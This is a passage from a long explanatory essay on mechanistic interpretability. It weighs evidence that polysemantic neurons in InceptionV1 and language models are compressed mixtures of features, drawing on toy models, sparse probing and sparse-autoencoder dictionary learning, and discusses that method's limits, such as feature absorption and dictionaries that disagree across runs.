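Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in this model. It gains nothing from its hidden ReLU, and training bypasses the ReLU whenever possible. They therefore trained another model to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity, with inputs between −1 and 1. The clean solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The model had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features this way.

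When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 1%, the layer contained both single-feature neurons and highly mixed ones, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly mixed. So the same training procedure can produce both kinds of neuron in one layer, as researchers had seen in real networks.

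Elhage and colleagues also worked out how the network corrects errors caused by some of its mixed neurons. In a simplified version of their example, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its activation to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. A second neuron strongly inhibits B's output when A would cause this false signal, and the output ReLU removes what is left. In this network, at least, it is accurate to say that the neuron responds to A and B, and other weights cancel the error that its response to A causes in B's output.

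Many neurons in the same model had one large weight and several small ones. All or nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from one feature, and the other features show up only at lower values. Someone who looked only at the top dataset examples would think the neuron responded to only one feature.

### The inference to InceptionV1

Elhage and colleagues argued that the toy models fit observations of real networks, which have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, and later layers detect rarer things, so their features should be sparser. In language models, the earliest neurons are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they respond to very specific cases, such as the word "die" in German rather than English.

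These are reasonable matches, but Olah and colleagues had proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, so the existence of such neurons is weak confirmation. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the coexistence of clean and mixed neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

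A deeper difficulty is that the experimenters chose the toy model's features. They know that x₃ and x₇ are separate inputs, so they can call a neuron with large weights from both a mixture. Calling 4e:55 a mixture requires assuming that cat faces and car fronts are separate features in InceptionV1, and people who hold the non-human view reject that assumption. If a toy model had a single feature for "cat face or car front", a neuron devoted to it would fire for both and still count as representing one feature.

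Even in a toy model, the features a network represents can differ from those the experimenters put in the data. Elhage and colleagues generated pairs of features, a and b, that were always active together but with unrelated strengths. When the model had too little room for both, it stored only their combination (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference (a − b)/√2, so it no longer had separate features for a and b, although the data did.

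The mathematics also doesn't require the entries to be human concepts. Column i of W could be the direction for cat faces, for one of Smolensky's microfeatures, or for a pattern nobody has a word for. The toy models make it plausible that a neuron like 4e:55 is a mixture, but they give no reason to think that the features it mixes are the things people see in its dataset examples.

### Compound words in language models

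Phrases are easier to define as features than cat faces. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so they read "social security" as two tokens even though the phrase means something different from its parts. A model would benefit from recognising thousands of such phrases, probably far more than it has neurons in a layer. Phrases are also well suited to compression, because only one two-token phrase can end at any given position, so two of them never interfere with each other as features 1 and 3 of the pentagon did.

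In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, limits each probe to the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1 it finds the best single neuron, and larger values show whether a small group does better.

They tested 21 compound words, comparing each with phrases that contained only one of its two parts. For each compound, they found many single neurons that separated the two sets almost perfectly. But when they tested the same neurons on much more text, each fired for a great variety of unrelated phrases, so a neuron that picked out "social security" in the first test was not a dedicated "social security neuron". One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".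 In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so its top examples alone would have been misleading.

A sum of several mixed neurons did much better. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but also to many other phrases, some of them more strongly. Because the other phrases differed from neuron to neuron, adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Overlapping codes are supposed to work this way, and Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example from a real language model.

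Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of compression in the weights. An idealised model of phrase detection predicts that neurons shared by many features will have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The biases suppress weak false signals, as the pentagon's bias did. In all seven models, neurons in the early layers showed this pattern much more than those in later layers. They inferred that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

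The middle layers contained neurons that each seemed to respond to a single feature. One responded to French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting the French neuron to zero throughout raised the prediction loss on French text but barely changed it on other text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average, but in the largest model by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved any neuron monosemantic, since a rare second meaning could go unnoticed among billions of tokens. The French neuron also fired on French names in English text, which shows how hard it is to define exactly what "French" means for the network.

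The evidence on compound words doesn't show what the network does with the sum. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and the three-neuron result reaches the second, that a specified readout can recover the feature accurately. A higher level requires changing the feature inside the network and observing the expected change in behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the context neurons but didn't report such a test for the "social security" sum, and they acknowledge that probing offers limited insight into causes. Probing can also test only for properties that a researcher has named. Gurnee and colleagues found verb neurons whose boundaries matched no ordinary grammatical category, and warned against assuming that a model's features will be convenient or familiar to people.

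*Polysemanticity or Polysemy? (2026)* points out that earlier studies didn't check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form, so their counts of mixed neurons in language models may be too high. For example, a neuron that responds only to the word "bank" could seem to mix two concepts because it fires for both river banks and savings banks.

### A connection that only does harm

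More recent evidence comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The researchers, at Anthropic, trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, in which they knew some of the features for certain. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, which are both the possible inputs and the possible predictions. Every signal from an input token to a prediction has to pass through just 256 numbers.

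Multiplying the weights along the direct path from one token to another gives a virtual weight, which measures how strongly the first token promotes the second as the next token. There are about 16.8 million virtual weights on this path (4,096 × 4,096), but the two tables of weights that produce them contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so the model can't set each virtual weight independently. If superposition works as the toy models suggest, some virtual weights should be side effects of others and serve no purpose of their own.

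Turner and colleagues found such connections. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", a word that occurs in capitalised paper titles, by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection worsens any prediction it affects, but other paths normally outweigh it, so it does little damage.

They scored each connection on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. To include the rest of the model, they replaced its hidden neurons with 4,096 learned features and expanded everything into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error; the trained model's loss was about 3.3 nats). The most effective connections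 were overwhelmingly helpful, and the harmful ones had smaller effects.

The "utions" connection is stronger evidence for compression than the match between toy models and real neurons, because nobody had to guess the features. Tokens are fixed parts of the model, there are 16 times as many of them as there are dimensions, and the loss shows directly that the connection is harmful. However, the loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have removed some harmful connections. The experiment shows that a trained language model tolerates the kind of noise that compression should cause, but it concerns interference between tokens in a shared list of numbers and doesn't break a polysemantic neuron down into parts.

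The learned features also left much unexplained. On average, 47.6% of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful, which would mean far more helpful connections than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would describe the model more simply. If so, the units they used, though partly built from ordinary tokens, aren't the simplest ones for describing its computation.

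### Mixed neurons without compression

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the network has room for every feature, as the earlier example with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) showed. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlap between feature directions, which excludes features at right angles, however mixed the neurons look. Rotating the axes to match such features separates them completely, so they are much easier to recover than features under true compression. In a layer with a ReLU, training somewhat favors aligning features with neurons, but only weakly if the features seldom occur together.

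Another possibility is that the network doesn't use directions for its features at all. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

Here ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is (3 + 0.52)/10 = 0.352. The first decimal place gives x to within a tenth, and the remaining digits give y. A neuron whose activation was t would respond to both quantities, but no weighted sum would separate them. Elhage and colleagues thought networks were unlikely to use this encoding often, because it is hard to learn and the network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them.

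Some computations also require mixed quantities. To multiply x by y, a network can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and approximate the two squares with simple units. A unit that responds to x + y will fire when either number is large, and a researcher who varied them one at a time would call it polysemantic. The unit mixes x and y because the calculation needs their sum, not to save space.

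Composition can mislead in the opposite direction, by making clean neurons look like a compressed code. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. Perhaps no single neuron detects this combination, but three together detect it well, as three neurons did for "social security". Those three could still be clean neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. So a group of neurons detecting a feature well is not enough to establish superposition. The case for superposition in the "social security" neurons also depends on the other phrases that activated them.

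Finally, neurons can become mixed by accident, even when there are plenty of neurons for all the features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows this with theory and experiments. Training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron. If 100 features each started with their strongest connection to a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron. Training can then strengthen the shared connection instead of separating the features, for reasons that include noise in the neurons and regularization, a penalty that keeps values such as weights or activations small. The paper presents this as a second origin of polysemantic neurons that can operate alongside compression.

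How often features share a neuron in large networks probably depends on the data. Features that often occur together would interfere if they shared a neuron, so training would tend to separate them. There is no such pressure on features that never occur together, and cat faces and car fronts almost never do.

An accidental pairing should usually change when researchers retrain the network from new random weights. A pairing that comes from compression may recur, because in the toy models, which features shared space depended strongly on which ones occurred together in the data.

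## What dictionary learning recovers from mixed neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found the three neurons that together pick out "social security" because they had decided in advance to look for that phrase. Dictionary learning doesn't require researchers to choose concepts beforehand. It represents a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set, and it learns that set from the activations alone. If neurons like 4e:55 are compressed mixtures of concepts, the learned directions ought to match those concepts.

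### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with a single hidden layer. Researchers first run the network they want to study on a great many texts or images and record the activations of one layer. Each recording is a vector x with one entry per neuron. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, converts x into a longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

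f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here E is a table of weights, and c and b are biases. There are usually several times as many latents as neurons. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents:

x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each latent has its own direction dᵢ, with an entry for every neuron, so the formula also divides the activation of any single neuron into contributions from the active latents. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce the loss

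L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activation of every latent. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Many versions fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

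Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and an autoencoder has learned three latents with these directions: cat (0.5, 0.87), car (0.5, −0.87) and grass (−1, 0). The encoder and decoder use the same directions, and the biases are zero. A picture of a cat gives the activations (1, 1.73). The dot product of these activations with each direction is 2 for cat, −1 for car and −1 for grass, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds neuron 1 as 2 × 0.5 = 1.

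| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat latent | Car latent | Neuron 1 rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Car | 1 | −1.73 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

Neuron 1 activates equally for the cat and the car, so the autoencoder can tell them apart only by using neuron 2. When both are present, the latents account for only half of neuron 1's activation.

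The penalty matters because many sums can produce the same activations. In this example the three directions add up to zero, so latent values of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild the cat picture just as well as 2, 0 and 0. The first set adds up to 5 and the second to 2, so training favours the second. The penalty also introduces a small error. With λ = 0.1, the loss for the cat picture is lowest when the cat latent is 1.95 instead of 2.

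Recovering a long sparse list exactly from a short one is a very hard computational problem, and a sparse autoencoder solves it only approximately. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw this as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot read, whereas an autoencoder's encoder does about as much computation as one layer of the network.

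### Latents in a one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers recorded the layer's activations at 8 billion points and trained autoencoders on them with between 512 and 131,072 latents, focusing on one with 4,096.

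One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from about 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic in this way. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for each neuron and found only one neuron with any Arabic, in a single example. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction had sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and the three largest entries were negative.

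They chose this latent, and others for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data in letters, digits and a few symbols), partly because a simple program could check them. To judge more typical latents, team member Adam Jermyn rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A high score required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the inputs that activated the unit and the tokens it promoted. The sample inputs came from 11 bands covering the whole range of activation, and Jermyn scored each band separately.

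Jermyn scored 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the latents' bands and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

The gap is large, although one rater on the team that developed the method gave all the scores. The evidence for mixtures comes from the latents' score rather than the neurons', because a human rater would also have no hypothesis for a neuron that detected a single non-human property.

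Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated tests on more units. In one test, Claude, Anthropic's language model, read examples of text that activated a unit, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude judged from the explanation whether the unit would promote a given token. It averaged 74% accuracy for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

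These comparisons left out 460 of the 4,096 latents. Of those, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and the other 292 fired on fewer than one in a million and were unusual in other ways. Neel Nanda, who repeated the work on another one-layer model, described a similar group in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. Many of Nanda's latents were interpretable, but more than half fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. The direction reappeared when Nanda retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, which suggests that it reflects something in the model, but Nanda could not work out what it meant. It may be systematic noise, but a non-human feature would also recur and be hard to describe.

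Nanda also measured how many neurons each latent's direction involved. A single neuron explained 4% of the directions well, two to ten neurons explained another 4%, and the remaining 92% involved many neurons. If the latents are the model's features, very few of them correspond to a single neuron.

### Do the latents belong to the model or to its data?

Text has structure before any network processes it, so an autoencoder might learn a latent for Arabic just because Arabic text forms a distinct cluster, even if the model never used the distinction.

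Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the numbers within each of their model's tables of weights, which kept the individual weights but destroyed everything the model had learned. An autoencoder trained on the shuffled model still produced many latents that fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training had created structure beyond what the text alone provided. Researchers have since disputed that conclusion, based on tests of untrained networks.

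Interventions are better evidence, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how later parts of the model use the activations. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero in one passage, the model's predictions got worse for every token in Arabic script and slightly better for a full stop. They also held a latent at a high value while the model continued the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the generated text matched their interpretation of the latent.

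They then compared the latents with those from a second model, trained on the same text from a different random start. The Arabic latent had a close counterpart, and the correlation between their activations was 0.91. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. So the latents are more reproducible than the neurons, as expected if both models had learned similar features but distributed them differently over their neurons. However, the test was lenient because the two models differed only in their random starting points.

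*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results in multilayer Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The work focused mainly on the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A language model wrote explanations of the latents and used them to predict activations. In the early layers, these predictions were much more accurate for latents than for individual entries of the list, random directions, or directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that features there may be harder to explain from their inputs.

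The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents listed scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The highest-scoring of these responded to the number 5 but also, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, so it still looked mixed.

When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that fired on apostrophes, the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict "s" next, as in "let's". They also had the model complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and replaced the values of a few latents with those from a sentence that had "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". This moved the model's predictions towards those for the other sentence, and it took fewer replacements than with directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. An autoencoder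 trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

These results support the idea that language models represent features as directions, but we can learn less from them about polysemantic neurons. The entries of the residual stream aren't neurons in the usual sense, because its axes are largely arbitrary, like those of the pentagon model.

### Splitting neurons in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the first five main layers of the network that contains 4e:55. Curve detectors were a natural test case because researchers had already mapped them closely and no known neuron covered certain orientations. Gorton measured how the latents responded to artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others detected curves at several of the missing orientations.

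The new detectors are hard to explain if neurons are the only units of representation. They have a clear meaning and complete a family whose other members people had already studied, yet nobody had found them by looking at neurons one at a time.

Gorton also split individual neurons. Researchers had been unable to classify one neuron in the second of the five layers. The autoencoder divided its activation among latents for features with no obvious property in common: brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex striped patterns.

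A neuron in the fifth layer responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected the third latent was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the third latent fell and that of each single-curve latent rose.

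This fits Gorton's suspicion, but a stronger penalty could have the same effect on a real shared feature. Suppose the network used one direction for "either curve" and a perpendicular direction for the left curve specifically. A left curve would activate both. If each had a strength of 1, using a separate latent for each direction would add 2 to the penalty, while using a single latent pointing halfway between them would add only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours one latent per curve even when the network also has a shared signal. The same would be true of a signal shared by cats and cars.

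Another neuron in the fifth layer is the one of the three that can most plausibly be read as a single feature. It responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder seemed to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Most people would call the original neuron a boundary detector with a bias towards animals rather than polysemantic. An autoencoder's ability to split a neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron's parts were unrelated.

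Gorton presents these cases as examples and doesn't try to show how common they are. Gorton also doesn't decompose 4e:55 itself into features. Gorton trained a preliminary autoencoder on layer 4e, but reported only how its latents were distributed over the layer's parallel branches.

### Why the results favour mixtures

Many of the parts that autoencoders recovered from polysemantic neurons were things people can name, such as Arabic script or a curve at a certain angle. The non-human view gives no particular reason to expect this. If a neuron had a single indivisible meaning, an autoencoder might split its activation into fragments as puzzling as the original.

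Researchers name these categories only after the latents have been learned, and some latents have surprised them. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to base64. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three, of which one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, this latent had a short description that nobody had thought to look for.

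The names also predict what happens when researchers change the latents, which is stronger evidence than a high rating. A person can find a pattern in almost any set of examples, but finding one wouldn't make the model write Arabic when researchers increase the supposed Arabic latent. For latents tested this way, the name describes something the model uses. Researchers have tested only a small fraction of all latents, and the best-documented ones were the easiest to check.

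The mixture view's explanation of why neurons are mixed has less support. Before settling on autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition. In some of these models, only one neuron could be active at a time, which left no room for overlapping directions, yet individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explained this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other 75% of cases, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss,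 although there is no compression in the sense of the toy models.

No autoencoder could split that neuron, because the layer's activations are identical for A and B. Dictionary learning can recover only distinctions that the layer has kept. When it does separate two of a neuron's responses, as with neuron 1 in the cat and car example, the information it uses may come entirely from other neurons, and later layers might not use that information.

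### What the latents leave out

A sum of latents never matches the original activations exactly. To measure how much this matters, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the damage with that from setting the whole layer to zero:

share recovered = (loss with layer at zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with layer at zero − original loss)

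The autoencoder with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against taking these figures at face value. They expected a long tail of rare features that each contribute little to the average loss, so recovering the last few percent would take more and more latents.

The choice of baseline also affects the percentage. Suppose the original loss is 3 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.42. If setting the layer to zero raises the loss to 5, the autoencoder has recovered 79%. If setting the layer to zero raises the loss to 13, the figure is 96%, although the reconstruction raises the loss by the same amount in both cases.

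Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, proposed a more demanding comparison, based on how much less computing power it would take to train a model as bad as the damaged one. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single point usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The researcher Leo Gao agreed in a reply that measuring recovery against a layer set to zero gives "misleadingly big numbers". Nanda agreed with the principle but noted that it is difficult to convert a rise in loss into computing power. The estimate is rough because it depends on extrapolation, but it suggests that a reconstruction can look nearly complete while missing much of what a model has learned.

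The second model in Claflin's experiments could predict some of what an autoencoder had missed, so the remainder isn't just random noise. Some of it may be rare but ordinary concepts that a larger autoencoder would find. Some may be structure that isn't a sum of directions, and non-human features could be there too. We can't tell from the readable latents what the remainder contains.

### The method's standing in 2026

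The early results led many researchers to hope that larger autoencoders would eventually provide a full list of a model's parts. That hope faded in 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 overview for general readers. Different teams got different latents from the same model, and some latents were vaguer than their labels. A latent named "God", for example, might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

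Two of the leading research teams have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now prioritized research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

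The shift was largely a response to practical needs, such as investigating misbehaviour by recent models and monitoring reasoning they don't put into words. It is evidence that full decomposition is harder than researchers had hoped. But it doesn't count against the view that polysemantic neurons are mixtures, because a network could be a compressed mixture of ordinary concepts and still have too many to list.

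Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new variant. But each latent is a number and a set of examples, and an expert still has to work out what the examples have in common. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves" and presents a method that translates activations directly into text. Lindsey thinks this kind of translation is more tractable than a complete account of mechanisms, but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

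Cammarata has a more basic objection to the approach. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the network, and researchers who study its latents usually stop looking at the network's own neurons. Cammarata accepts that there may be no alternative if networks do mix unrelated concepts in their neurons, but denies that InceptionV1 does this.

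## The view that the method partly imposes the human concepts it finds

Sceptics of dictionary learning accept that many latents are readable, but argue that the network may not compute with the concepts in their labels. The sparsity penalty may favour certain ways of dividing up the activations. The text may contain recognisable units before any network processes it. Whoever writes the labels may also read a concept into a latent that tracks something else. If these effects explain most readable latents, then splitting a neuron like 4e:55 into "cat" and "car" wouldn't show that the network treats cats and cars separately.

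### What the sparsity penalty rewards

The penalty favours describing each input with as little latent activation as possible, even if the network uses more features than the description does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects a broad feature and a narrower one that never occurs without it, such as a feature for words that start with S and a feature for the word "short".

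Suppose a language model has a direction p for "starts with S" and a direction q, at right angles to it, for the word "short". The word "sand" produces the activation p, and "short" produces p + q. The obvious dictionary has one latent for p and one for q, and "short" activates both. Another dictionary has latents with the directions p and p + q. Its encoder computes the first latent as the activation's dot product with p − q, which is 1 for "sand" but 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct every word's activation exactly.

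| Input | Obvious dictionary: "S" latent, "short" latent | Other dictionary: "S" latent, "short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

If 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other words starting with S, the average penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the obvious dictionary and 0.25 for the other. If every direction must have length 1, the "short" latent needs a value of √2 to rebuild p + q, and the average rises to 0.27, still below 0.30. Training therefore favours a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The autoencoder they trained on artificial data with these frequencies learned the absorbed version. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them.

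They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, by asking it for the first letters of words. In one public dictionary, a latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a second latent, which fired on variants of "short", was active instead. Removing the second latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect disappeared when they first took out the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S". So the model was still using the broad feature for this word, but the dictionary had moved it into another latent. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

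In this example, the network's own feature was an ordinary human concept, and the penalty made the dictionary represent it less accurately. Absorption hides a broad feature behind narrower ones, but it doesn't generally turn strange features into familiar ones.

That matters if 4e:55 detects a property shared by cats and cars. The penalty would favour separate "cat" and "car" latents that each absorb the shared direction, as in the earlier example of two curves. The "starts with S" latent remained separate because many other words start with S. A latent for a property that occurs only with cats and cars would have no other inputs to fire on, so the dictionary might contain two readable latents and none for the property they share.

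### Dictionaries that disagree

A larger dictionary can also combine features that the network represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, it can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both sets of latents are readable, but the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the network has six features.

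To see whether this happens in practice, they compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Some of these resembled several of its latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

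Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The Einstein latent is therefore not indivisible. But the parts come from another sparse autoencoder, which explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so there is no more reason to think they are the network's own features. The dictionary size a researcher chooses partly determines whether the method finds a single latent for Einstein or separate ones for broader concepts such as scientists and Germany.

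Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched latents across each pair and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other autoencoder. In a layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 in a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B.

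Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but the latent it was matched with in another autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A latent with a good explanation may therefore not appear in another run.

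The amount of overlap depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. These autoencoders used TopK, which keeps the k most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older sparsity penalty, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it.

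Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend the method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because they compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a match. Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents responded mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

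Although the unstable latents differed individually from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues think that autoencoders choose axes arbitrarily within this part of the space, just as two people can draw different axes on a sheet of paper and give the same point different coordinates without either being wrong. If so, we can learn little from individual unstable latents about which features the network uses. Knowing which region they share doesn't help much either, because its effective dimension is around 60% of that of the whole space.

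### Concepts with the wrong shape

Some concepts may be impossible to isolate with a single latent, however large the dictionary, because of how the network arranges them. In a standard autoencoder, each latent fires for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents three concepts along one direction, at strengths 1, 2 and 3. A latent that fires above 1.5 responds to the second and third concepts, and one that fires below 2.5 responds to the first and second, but no latent can respond to the second alone.

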